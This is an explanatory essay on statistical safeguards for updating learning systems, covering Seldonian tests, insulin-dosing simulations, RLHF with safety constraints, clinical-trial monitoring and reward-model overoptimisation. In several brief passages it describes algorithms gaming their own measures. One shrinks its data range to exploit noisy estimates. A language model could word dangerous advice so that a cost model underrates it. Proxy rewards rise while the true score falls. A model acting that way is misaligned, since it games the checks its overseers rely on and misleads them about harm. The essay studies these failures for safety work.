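An estimate from logged data can favour a new policy by chance, so a developer needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to replace a policy that people rely on. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed one. The user sets a minimum performance and an accepted error rate, and the algorithm changes the policy only if a statistical test supports the change. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to any harm that a user can measure. One of its examples was insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

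### What the guarantee means

The 2019 framework requires a learning algorithm to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where *D* is the data, *a* is the algorithm and *a*(*D*) is the policy it produces from that data. The function *g* measures harm, on a scale where anything above zero is unacceptable. It could be, for example, the new policy's rate of harm minus the baseline policy's. The accepted chance of failure is δ, often 5%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet such a constraint "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

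In Meta's training, a high enough score for "love" reactions could offset a loss of safety, but here no amount of reward makes up for breaking the limit.

The probability is taken over the data, so if a developer repeated the whole process many times with fresh data, at most 5% of the runs should end with an unacceptable policy. The share of approved updates that are acceptable can still be far below 95% if training mostly produces unacceptable candidates. Suppose training produces 100 candidates, of which 90 are unacceptable. A test that wrongly passes 5% of those will approve 4.5 of them on average. If it also approves half of the ten acceptable candidates, nearly half of all approved updates are unacceptable.

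### How the test works

UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial, describes the simplest version:

1. Software splits the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Using only the candidate data, it searches for a policy that earns a high reward and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Using only the safety data, it calculates a cautious upper bound on the harm from that one policy.
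4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy can stay in use.

The upper bound is

$$U=\bar g+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

where *ḡ* is the average harm score over *m* cases in the safety data, *s* is the standard deviation, and *t* is a multiplier of about 1.65 when δ is 5% and *m* is large. Suppose a new policy lowers harm by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 cases the bound is about +0.07, so the old policy stays. With 400 cases it is about −0.02, and the new policy passes. "No Solution Found" may therefore mean only that there is too little data.

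The search must not use the safety data, because some of the many policies it tries will look safe by chance, just as testing many subgroups of patients can produce false alarms. For the same reason, a candidate tends to look better on the data the software used to choose it than it would on new data. The tutorial therefore doubles the margin in step 2, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the test on the safety data.

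The formula assumes that the average of many cases follows a bell curve, which is usually reasonable but not exactly true. A stricter bound avoids this assumption but needs much more data. Thomas and colleagues compared the two on an invented hiring problem, in which predictions of job applicants' ability must not favour one group. The strict version needed data on about 300,000 applicants to find a solution more than half the time, while the approximate version needed about 10,000. The insulin experiment used the approximate version.

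### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which damages their health over the years. Too much can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A device or app called a bolus calculator recommends a dose:

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood sugar}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

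*CF* and *CR* are settings that a doctor adjusts for each person. In an invented example, a person has a blood sugar of 132 and a target of 108, and eats a 60-gram meal. With a *CF* of 12 and a *CR* of 10, the formula gives 2 + 6 = 8 units. Lowering *CR* to 8.5 raises the dose to about 9.1 units. In the simulated patient, a *CR* of about 10 was close to ideal, while 8.5 often caused low blood sugar.

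The experiment used a virtual adult patient in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. An imagined doctor proposed a range for each setting, and the calculator drew new values from those ranges every day. Because the values varied, the records had the overlap that off-policy evaluation needs.

The algorithm could then choose one of 27 narrower ranges. Because there were so few candidates, the researchers tested each one on all of the data instead of splitting it. To account for the repeated testing, they divided the 5% error rate among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the original policy, so each bound had an error rate of about 0.18%.

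The reward penalised blood sugar on either side of the target, low values twice as heavily. The constraint was that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, must not become more common. A comparison algorithm used the same reward and candidates but had no constraint.

Across 200 trials, the comparison algorithm often chose a policy that made low blood sugar more common when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. It had only a noisy estimate of the reward, so a harmful policy could look best by chance. A larger penalty would not have removed the noise. The Seldonian algorithm did not make low blood sugar more common in any of the trials. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with five months.

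The Seldonian algorithm's caution caused little delay. It began to change the policy frequently with about 75 days of data, which was also when the comparison algorithm became 95% reliable. But the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, even with no failures in 200 trials. The result also depended partly on an approximate model of the patient, which the researchers used to reduce noise. Without that model, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes chose a harmful policy, though in well under 5% of trials.

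Both algorithms increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which they had not been set up to avoid. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the Seldonian algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. This was correct because each of the 27 candidates would have either broken the constraint or lowered the reward.

The framework can protect each person, not just people on average. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten virtual adults and four constraints, and the failure rate stayed well below 5% for each person. A chatbot user rarely gives enough feedback for a personal guarantee, but a developer could set a separate constraint for each group of users. Such constraints might have exposed the chatbot that gave harmful advice to 2% of its simulated users, if someone had identified that group and measured harm by something other than the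 group's ratings.

A later demonstration, Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, shows how such an algorithm can exploit its own estimates. It used a different virtual patient and let the algorithm choose the size of the new range as well as its position. The algorithm shrank the range until it contained only a few days of data, so the estimate depended largely on chance. The demonstration's developers had to hold the size constant. They warn readers not to use the software to change their own treatment, and the 2019 researchers didn't intend their algorithm for clinical use either.

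### The same test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the procedure to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained two scoring models on human comparisons of replies, one for helpfulness and one, called the cost model, for harm. They then trained each language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost, plus a margin, below a limit. For the safety test, the new model answered prompts the researchers had kept out of training, and the cost model scored the answers.

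Unlike hospitals testing a treatment policy, developers can run a new language model on thousands of test prompts before any user sees its replies, so their test doesn't need likelihood ratios.

With δ set at 10%, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, and none of the runs returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test, so these runs don't show whether the test would reject a bad one.

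In another experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model once under each of five different limits. An older method with no margin or final test broke the two strictest limits, and the new method met all five. By the cost model's scores, 1 to 3% of replies from the three new models were still unsafe.

A model can pass the test even if some of its replies are unsafe, because the constraint applies to the average cost. If 99 replies score −5 and one very harmful reply scores +20, the average is −4.75, well below a limit of zero. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful replies should use that share in *g*.

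Relying on a learned measure of harm is a more serious weakness. The guarantee covers the cost model's score, and the same cost model both guides the training and scores the test replies. This is the risk already described for OpenAI's sycophancy score. A language model could learn to word dangerous advice so politely that the cost model underestimates the harm, and still pass the test. People could label a random sample of the test replies to check the scores.

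GPT-4 served as a separate judge on 100 prompts. It rated the new method's reply as less harmful than the older method's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This suggests a real but modest improvement.

### 1,750 tests a year

A company that keeps learning from its users has to run the test again and again. The 2015 paper includes an algorithm for this called Daedalus, which keeps collecting data and proposing new policies, with an error rate of δ for each. The paper originally put the chance of ever approving a bad policy at no more than 2δ, regardless of the number of updates. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit for *k* updates to

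$$\min\{1,\,k\delta\}$$

With δ at 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, so it no longer guarantees anything. A five-hour loop like the one for Cursor's Composer would reach that point in just over four days.

With about 1,750 checkpoints a year and a 5% chance of approving each unacceptable candidate, an average of up to about 88 bad updates a year could pass. That worst case assumes every candidate is slightly unacceptable. Fewer would pass if most candidates were real improvements, but a developer can't assume they are, because that is what the test is meant to check.

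To keep the chance of even one bad update in a year at 5%, the developer can divide the 5% equally, which leaves about 0.00003 for each update. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any outcome between 0 and 1, gives a sample size that is sufficient to estimate a harm rate to within ε:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The table uses an ε of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

| Schedule and guarantee | δ for each update | Replies to grade per update | Replies to grade per year |
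|---|---|---|---|
| One update a year | 0.05 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Weekly, 5% over the year | 0.001 | 3.5 million | 180 million |
| Every five hours, 5% per update | 0.05 | 1.5 million | 2.6 billion |
| Every five hours, 5% over the year | 0.00003 | 5.2 million | 9.2 billion |

The stricter guarantee needs only about 3.5 times as many replies per update, because the logarithm grows slowly. The number of updates has a much larger effect. Switching from a five-hour loop to weekly releases, with the same guarantee for the year, cuts the total number of replies about fifty-fold. People can't grade billions of replies, so a five-hour loop would need an automated judge, which would introduce its own errors.

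Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when harm is rare. If none of the sampled replies is harmful, about 3,000 are enough to show that the harm rate is below 0.1% with a δ of 5%, and about 10,500 with a δ of 0.00003. This test works only for a model much safer than the limit. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of 10,500 would contain about five harmful replies on average, so the model would almost certainly fail.

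A developer can give the test before update *k* an error rate of δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so that the rates never add up to more than δ, and doesn't have to decide in advance how many updates there will be. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test before the 1,750th update would then need about 9 million replies, six times as many as a single test at error rate δ.

### Looking at the results early

Clinical trials have a similar problem. An independent committee often examines the results while a trial is still running, so that it can stop the trial if the treatment is harmful or clearly works. But if statisticians test a useless treatment at the 5% level at each of five evenly spaced points in the trial, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

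The standard solution is *alpha-spending*, in which statisticians plan in advance how much of the trial's total error rate, alpha, each look may use. With five looks and equal thresholds, each test uses a level of about 1.6%. This is higher than the 1% that comes from dividing 5% by five, because the looks share much of their data and their errors tend to coincide. Many trials use almost none of the error rate early on, which leaves about 4% for the final look. Stopping early for success then requires overwhelming evidence. The rules for stopping because of harm can be looser, since the two mistakes have different consequences.

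In a trial, researchers look repeatedly at the data on one treatment, whereas a company that retrains its model has a new candidate each time, so it has to divide the error rate among candidates as well as among looks. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) combines planned looks with "alpha-investing", in which each test uses up part of the allowed error rate and each approval restores some of it. This lets testing continue indefinitely without the thresholds shrinking towards zero, but it weakens the guarantee, which limits the expected number or proportion of bad approvals instead of the chance of making even one.

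*Confidence sequences* remove the need to plan the looks. An ordinary upper bound is valid at one sample size, chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives a bound *U*ₙ after every observation, such that

$$\Pr\left(\mu\le U_n\ \text{for every } n\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

where μ is the true harm rate. Engineers can check the results after every reply and stop whenever they like, and the guarantee still holds. A crude way to build one is to use Hoeffding's inequality with an error rate of δ/(*n*(*n* + 1)) at reply *n*. After 1.5 million replies, its margin is about 0.0032, compared with 0.001 for a single planned look. Newer methods give much narrower margins.

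Confidence sequences suit a gradual release. A company could give a new checkpoint to 1% of users, withdraw it as soon as the lower bound on harm rises above the limit, and expand the release once the upper bound falls below that limit. The company would still have to control the error rate across all the checkpoints it tries.

### Small losses that each pass

Tests often allow an update to cause a small loss, up to a limit called the non-inferiority margin, because proving that it is no worse at all would take too much data. Feng and colleagues count an update as acceptable if no measure falls by more than its margin and at least one improves. Small losses can therefore add up across updates, as in the earlier rollback example, even if the test never makes a mistake.

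One example in the paper is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It found 87% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. Suppose the margin is two percentage points, and each update finds 1.9 points fewer blockages but clears 0.1 points more of the other scans. Each update falls within the margin when compared with the previous version, but after ten updates the software finds only 68% of the blockages and clears 90% of the other scans.

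Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it occurred regularly under rules that did not control the error rate. Their own rules reduced it without approving far fewer good updates.

Comparing every update with the original version prevents a gradual decline over many updates, but it allows later improvements to be lost. If a later version of ContaCT found 95% of blockages, an update that found only 86% could still pass, because it would be compared with the original's 87%. A developer can instead require each update to pass against both the original and the best version so far. Daedalus similarly lets its user raise the minimum performance as policies improve.

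The test data also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose all 1,750 checkpoints have a true harm rate of 5%, and engineers test each on the same 1,000 prompts. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will probably be about 3%. An engineer who picks that checkpoint will mistake chance for improvement. If the engineers then build the next version from it, they begin to fit the model to the test set, even though they never train on the prompts.

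Fresh test data for every update would solve this, but collecting it is expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative that earlier researchers developed. The tester reports only coarse results and applies a stricter threshold to account for what the developer could have learned from them. If the tester reports only pass or fail, ten rounds of testing can lead a developer to at most 1,023 candidates, so the tester can divide the allowed error rate by 1,023. Feng and colleagues refined this by accounting for the similarity between successive versions of a model. Their method controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than the earlier methods.

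The 2015 researchers reused test data themselves. Their guarantee strictly applies only to a version of Daedalus that discards its test data after each new policy, but their experiments used a version that kept the data, because a growing test set allows more improvements to pass. They argued that the bias would be small, and at most 0.6% of the policies Daedalus approved in any experiment were worse than the minimum.

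### When the patients or users change

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the test data. The 2015 paper states this assumption and notes that advertisers often retrain their systems every day because users' behaviour changes. The calculations also assume that the data is genuine, and Ozisik and Thomas showed that a few false records can defeat the test.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms that try to respect a safety limit during training. They trained each algorithm on a single simulated patient for each combination of three kinds of diabetes treatment and three age groups, then tested it on patients it had not seen. None of the algorithms was Seldonian, so the experiment tests the assumption behind the guarantee above but not the guarantee itself.

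Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients' blood sugar in the healthy range 83 to 89% of the time. With new patients, this fell to 74 to 78%, below the researchers' 80% standard. The drop was 8 to 13 percentage points, or roughly two to three fewer hours a day in the healthy range. The eighth algorithm did badly with everyone. Training on one patient is an extreme case, and a more varied group would probably have narrowed the gap.

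Kwon and colleagues then added a "shield", which predicts a patient's blood sugar after each possible action and discourages actions that look dangerous. It adapts its predictions to each patient without retraining the policy. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield increased time in the healthy range by up to 14 points. The gains were smaller in other groups, and for patients without pumps, three of the algorithms produced more variable blood sugar with the shield. The shield also depends on its predictions, which an unannounced meal could make less accurate.

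A chatbot's measured safety can change in the same way, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of requests from most users and 5% of requests from vulnerable users. If vulnerable users send 1% of requests, the overall rate is about 0.15%, and the model passes a test with a limit of 0.2%. If their share rises to 4%, the overall rate rises to about 0.3%, and the model fails. The developer could not have predicted this by testing a larger sample of the earlier users. They would have to either repeat the test on recent conversations, even if the model has already passed, or set a separate limit for vulnerable users.

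An update to a model like Cursor's can also change who uses it, because dissatisfied users may leave. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a service treats one group worse than others, members of that group may leave, the next training set then contains fewer of them, and the bias can grow. Conformal methods, which a later section covers, can correct for some of the changes that a new policy causes, but not for users who have left and no longer appear in the data. To detect that loss, a developer could randomly assign users to the new or the old version and, as in a clinical trial, keep those who leave in the analysis.

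## Two health apps that learned during clinical trials

Oralytics and HeartSteps, two phone apps from overlapping research teams, changed their policies while people in clinical trials were using them, whereas the insulin algorithms learned in a simulator. Oralytics encourages people to brush their teeth, and HeartSteps encourages them to walk. Both repeatedly decide whether to send the user a message.

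### How Oralytics decides

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, the app either sent a prompt or sent nothing, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

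The algorithm uses four facts about the person's situation: whether it is morning or evening, how well they brushed in the past week, how many prompts they have had recently, and whether they opened the app the day before. It chooses by *Thompson sampling*, a method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one:

1. The algorithm stores an estimate of how much a prompt would raise the reward in each situation, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
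2. Before a decision, it takes the person's current situation from the sensor and app data.
3. It calculates the probability that a prompt would earn more than sending nothing.
4. It sends a prompt with roughly that probability.
5. Every Sunday morning, it updates the estimates using data from everyone who has joined the trial so far.

Suppose the estimated benefit of a prompt is 10 seconds of good brushing, with a standard deviation of 20. The probability that the true benefit is above zero is then 69%, so the app sends a prompt about 69% of the time. If more data reduces the standard deviation to 5, the probability rises to 98%. The app therefore experiments less as evidence builds up. Oralytics uses a smoothed version of this rule, so small changes in the estimates do not cause sudden jumps in the probability of sending a prompt.

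All participants shared one set of estimates, because 140 noisy decisions are too few to learn much about one person. Trella and colleagues later compared this with separate learning for each person, in a simulation built from the trial's data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with shared estimates and 69.4 with separate ones. They concluded that sharing was worthwhile, but a gain of 0.3 seconds is very small, and the two methods gave practically the same results for people in the bottom quarter.

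### From random suggestions to a learning app

HeartSteps did not learn during its first trial. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes that trial, in which 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a fixed 30% chance of sending an activity suggestion.

This is a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises every decision instead of assigning each person to one treatment for the whole study. An ordinary trial with 37 people has 37 random assignments, but this one could have up to 7,770. Researchers can compare the half-hours after the app sent a suggestion with the half-hours after it sent nothing. Because chance alone determined whether the app sent a suggestion, the comparison avoids the confounding that made the sepsis records hard to interpret.

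In the first trial, suggestions became less effective the longer people stayed in the study. The team used data from that trial to choose which facts about a person's situation the learning algorithm should consider, to set the algorithm's starting estimates, and to build a simulation for testing it. In that simulation, the new algorithm earned more reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37 people.

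The second version was for people with stage 1 hypertension, a mild form of high blood pressure. Its reward was the logarithm of the number of steps a person took in the half-hour after each decision. Unlike Oralytics, it learned separately for each person, updating its estimates every night. Gazi and colleagues recommend the same cycle for such systems in general: letting the algorithm learn during a deployment, analysing the data afterwards under human oversight, and using the findings to redesign the algorithm for the next deployment.

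### Counting the burden of a prompt

A prompt that works today can make later ones less effective, because people get annoyed or stop noticing them. An algorithm that maximises only the immediate reward will therefore send too many. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) deal with this by subtracting a cost:

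$$R = Q - C$$

*Q* is brushing quality, measured as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. It stops at 180, so the algorithm gains nothing by encouraging people to brush for longer than that. *C* is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, the cost is

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}\left[\bar B > 111 \text{ and } \bar A > 0.5\right] + \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}\left[\bar A > 0.8\right]$$

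where *B̄* is the person's average brushing quality over the past week and *Ā* is the share of recent decisions that led to a prompt, with recent days counting more in both. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The first cost applies to people who already brush well and have had prompts more than half the time. The second applies to anyone who has had them more than 80% of the time.

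In an invented example, someone has averaged 115 seconds over the past week and received prompts 60% of the time. Tonight they would score 110 seconds without a prompt and 118 with one, so the prompt raises the immediate reward by 8 seconds. But it would also make each of the next six prompts 2 seconds less effective, a total loss of 12 seconds. If ξ₁ is 12, the corrected reward for sending the prompt is 118 − 12 = 106, which is less than 110, so the app should send nothing. If they had received prompts only 40% of the time, nothing would be subtracted and the prompt would be the better choice.

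The researchers chose the real values of ξ₁ and ξ₂ using simulations and expert judgement. The simulations relied on earlier brushing data from people who had received no prompts, which could not show how quickly prompts become a burden, so the values were educated guesses. The team sensibly used the corrected reward only to train the algorithm and still judged the algorithm by brushing quality alone.

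HeartSteps had data on how people responded to repeated suggestions. It keeps a running "dosage", *X*, which it updates at each decision time:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + E_{t+1}$$

*E* is 1 if the app has sent a message since the last decision and 0 otherwise. A message's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. The algorithm then calculates the probability that a suggestion's immediate benefit exceeds the expected loss of future steps at the current dosage, instead of the probability that it exceeds zero.

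This correction was too weak at first. One person in the pilot of the second version did not respond to suggestions at all, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%. Another responded well until about 10 July, but the algorithm did not really begin to cut back until 16 July. Liao and colleagues revised the algorithm in response.

### Limits on what the algorithms could do

Neither algorithm wrote its own messages. When Oralytics decided to send a prompt, separate software picked one at random from a prepared collection, so the algorithm could not learn to use more manipulative wording. Some prompts offered a chance to win a gift for the participant or a charity, and others contained a question or feedback on brushing. HeartSteps sent nothing when its sensors suggested that the person might be driving.

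Both apps kept the probability of sending a message away from 0% and 100%. HeartSteps used limits of 10% and 80% in its pilot, and *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives 20% and 80% for the later trial. These limits let the algorithm keep learning if a person's response changes. They also keep the weights in off-policy evaluation small, at most 5 for a single decision when the minimum is 20%. But somebody who never benefits from suggestions still gets about one a day.

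Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, call the broader aim *algorithm fidelity*, the algorithm's responsibility to protect participants and preserve the scientific value of the data. The team had registered the trial's design in advance and wanted to avoid improvised changes, so it prepared responses to likely failures:

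- **A schedule made in advance.** Every morning, the system prepared 70 days of decisions for each person. It used current data for the first day, partly estimated data for the rest of the first two weeks, and a 50% chance of a prompt after that. A phone that could not get a new schedule kept using its last one.
- **A random fallback.** If the system failed to build a schedule from the learned policy, it gave each decision a 50% chance of a prompt.
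- **No learning from bad data.** If data was malformed or missing, the system stored the record but did not use it to update the policy.
- **Limits on the number of prompts.** Staff checked every day how many prompts each person had received and contacted the engineers if the number was too high or too low.

The team doesn't describe a test like Cursor's evaluation gate before each weekly update. Such a test was less necessary here because the worst result of a bad update would have been the wrong number of harmless messages.

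### What went wrong

The Oralytics team graded faults by severity. A red fault threatened participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, and a yellow one impaired the algorithm's ability to learn or personalise. Both triggered an immediate email to the engineers. The team had to document green faults so that later analyses could account for them.

The fallbacks turned some red faults into yellow ones, because people still received reasonable treatment while the engineers worked on the problem. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* that fallbacks can't always do this. If the database fails to save a record, for example, there may be no obvious substitute, and engineers may notice an excessive number of prompts in a week only after the week is over.

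The table gives the faults that affected the learning software during the main trial.

| Fault | Dates | People affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down | 16–17 November 2023 | 23 | Phones used their last schedule |
| The learning service went down | 24–25 January 2024 | 24 | Phones used their last schedule |
| The service could not read its database | 30 October and 17 November 2023, 21 February 2024 | 1, 1 and 5 | 50% chance of a prompt |
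| Data on app use was missing | 25–30 November and 15–16 December 2023 | 1 each day | The system did not learn from the affected data |

The team traced one yellow fault to a limit on requests per minute. As more people joined the trial, the software exceeded the limit and got empty replies, so engineers made its requests more efficient. Staff found a green fault when their dashboard showed that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The central controller had not waited long enough for the learning service to respond and had sent some people blank schedules. Engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

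Green seems too mild a grade for a fault that left people without prompts. It probably got that grade because the grading focused on the learning algorithm, and this fault came from another part of the system. The source makes no difference to participants, so it would be better to grade faults by their effect on them.

By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red faults. But an engineering problem outside the algorithm caused data for 7 of the 79 participants to be saved incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave those participants out of their analysis.

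When step counts reached HeartSteps late, its algorithm used estimates, and the true counts later overwrote them. According to Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, this made it impossible to reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions. They recommend saving the exact inputs, model state, random seeds and code version behind every decision. Their example of recording code versions comes from MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use among young adults, whose algorithm sometimes got the time of day wrong. The engineers fixed the bug during the pilot study and gave the corrected software a new version number, so researchers can tell which version made each decision.

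### Did the apps really learn?

An algorithm that makes random choices can appear to have learned a pattern when the result is due to chance. Both teams checked for this by resampling. They built a simulation in which a message had no effect in the situation of interest, ran the algorithm in it 500 times, and compared the results with the real trial.

Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations in Oralytics. The algorithm had learned that evening prompts helped people who had recently averaged about 28 seconds of brushing, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that morning prompts were not worthwhile for people who averaged about 100 seconds of brushing, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Both findings held up against the simulations. A third apparent finding, that morning prompts helped poor brushers who had received more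 prompts and had not opened the app, could easily have been due to chance.

The HeartSteps results are harder to interpret. Of 91 users, 63 had enough reliable data for the main test. For 18 of those 63, the algorithm's forecasts favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time. That count is weak evidence that the algorithm had learned to personalise, because about 20% of simulated trials in which suggestions had no effect had a more extreme count.

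The direction of the forecasts is more convincing. The algorithm favoured sending suggestions in 17 of the 18 cases, more than in any of the 500 simulated trials. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the 18 people individually, chance was unlikely to explain the results for 13 of them. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and split the cases by direction to refine an inconclusive first result, so the finding would be more secure if a new trial confirmed it.

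The team also tested which facts the algorithm had used to personalise its choices. A person's location and how much their step count usually varied at that time of day both appeared to influence those choices more than chance would explain. Engagement with the app did not, though the team had expected it to.

These tests assess whether the algorithm learned, which it can do without improving anyone's health. Trella and colleagues left the planned analysis of brushing to separate work. Even a clear benefit from prompts would not show that learning had helped, because everyone in the Oralytics trial had the learning algorithm. Random prompting lets researchers measure the effect of a prompt, but they would need a comparison group with a fixed policy to measure the effect of learning.

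The HeartSteps pilot also had no comparison group. Seven of its first eight participants walked more after the suggestions began, and the average for all eight rose by 125 steps in the half-hour after each decision time. We can't tell how much of this was due to the suggestions and how much to the novelty of the app or better weather. The Oralytics team planned to start its second phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

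### What a chatbot developer could copy

A developer could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old policy for several months. A/B tests compare versions, but once a company releases an update to everyone, no users remain on the old version for comparison. Keeping some users on it longer would help reveal slow changes, such as growing dependence, and the combined effect of many updates that each passed a test.

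Continued randomisation could work for narrow choices, such as whether a chatbot sends a reminder or ends a reply with a follow-up question. A month later, the developer could ask a sample of users whether the chatbot had helped them. One follow-up question is unlikely to have a measurable effect after a month, so for frequent choices it would be better to assign each user a random setting and keep it for a week or more.

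The reward for a chatbot could also account for burden on the user that appears later. Chai's engagement rewards increased with longer conversations and more return visits, whereas in Oralytics a large amount of recent contact counted as a reason to send less. A companion chatbot could similarly lose reward for encouraging someone to continue after several hours of use that day. The developer would have to choose the size of that penalty and could guess too high or too low, so it would need to measure users' well-being separately. It would also have to accept lower engagement, a commercial cost that the university researchers did not face.

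Saved versions are useful only if someone has the authority to go back to them. Clinical trials often have an independent safety board, which applies stopping rules like those described earlier. OpenAI's testers had doubts about HH, but the company released it anyway. A developer could authorise a named group to halt an update without first proving that it was harmful. It could also keep the previous version ready to take over, much as participants' phones kept their last schedule.

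### Countless replies and no consent form

Oralytics could choose at random between its two actions because both were acceptable. A chatbot has countless possible replies, and at most five can each have a 20% probability. Giving every reply even a tiny minimum probability would require the chatbot to give harmful answers occasionally. A developer can randomise safely only among a few options that people have already checked, and such randomising would not limit how training changes the rest of the model's behaviour.

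The measured outcome is also different. A toothbrush sensor measures brushing the same way whether or not the person liked the prompt, but flattery would still earn thumbs-up clicks if a chatbot's replies were randomised.

Participants in the Oralytics trial had agreed to join a study and knew the app was meant to change their behaviour. An ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles, had approved the consent procedures. Most people open a chatbot to get something done, and companies often rely on terms of service or an opt-out for consent, as GitHub does for training on individual Copilot users' data. That may be enough for testing the colour of a button, but it is much harder to defend for an experiment on how a chatbot responds to people in distress.

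A company could ask for volunteers for such experiments, tell them what might change and let them leave at any time. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the people most easily manipulated might be unlikely to sign up or too ready to agree, so the company would still need to monitor everyone else after release. Avoiding formal experiments does not remove the ethical problem, because releasing an update to everybody also exposes people to a policy with unknown long-term effects, and without a comparison group the company is less likely to discover them.

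## Limiting how far an update may move from a trusted model

An update to a language model can change every reply, whereas Oralytics and HeartSteps could only choose whether to send a message. Developers therefore often limit how far a new model may move from one they trust, usually by constraining the KL divergence between the two. Meta did this when it trained on "love" reactions.

### What a KL penalty limits

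The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the trusted model, called the reference model, and trains the new model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,a)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right]$$

where *r* is the proxy reward for reply *a* in conversation *x*, π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference model. The sum is the KL divergence in one conversation, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The weight λ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. A developer can also choose a budget for the average KL divergence and adjust λ during training to stay near it.

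The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two replies with equal probability, and one scores 1 point higher than the other. With λ = 0.5, the higher-scoring reply becomes about 7 times as likely as the other, and with λ = 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely. The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes. If an honest reply and a dishonest one have the same reward and the same original probability, they end up equally likely.

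### How the real score falls while the proxy rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a model moves further from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, used these as proxy rewards, and checked the results against the large model's "gold" score.

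The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is over-optimisation. The researchers fitted one curve for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* replies and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, *a* sets the early gain and *b* sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, best-of-*n* sampling raises the gold score most, by 1, at 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 replies. Choosing among 22,000 replies takes the policy to 9 nats and reduces the gain to 0.75, though the proxy score continues to rise.

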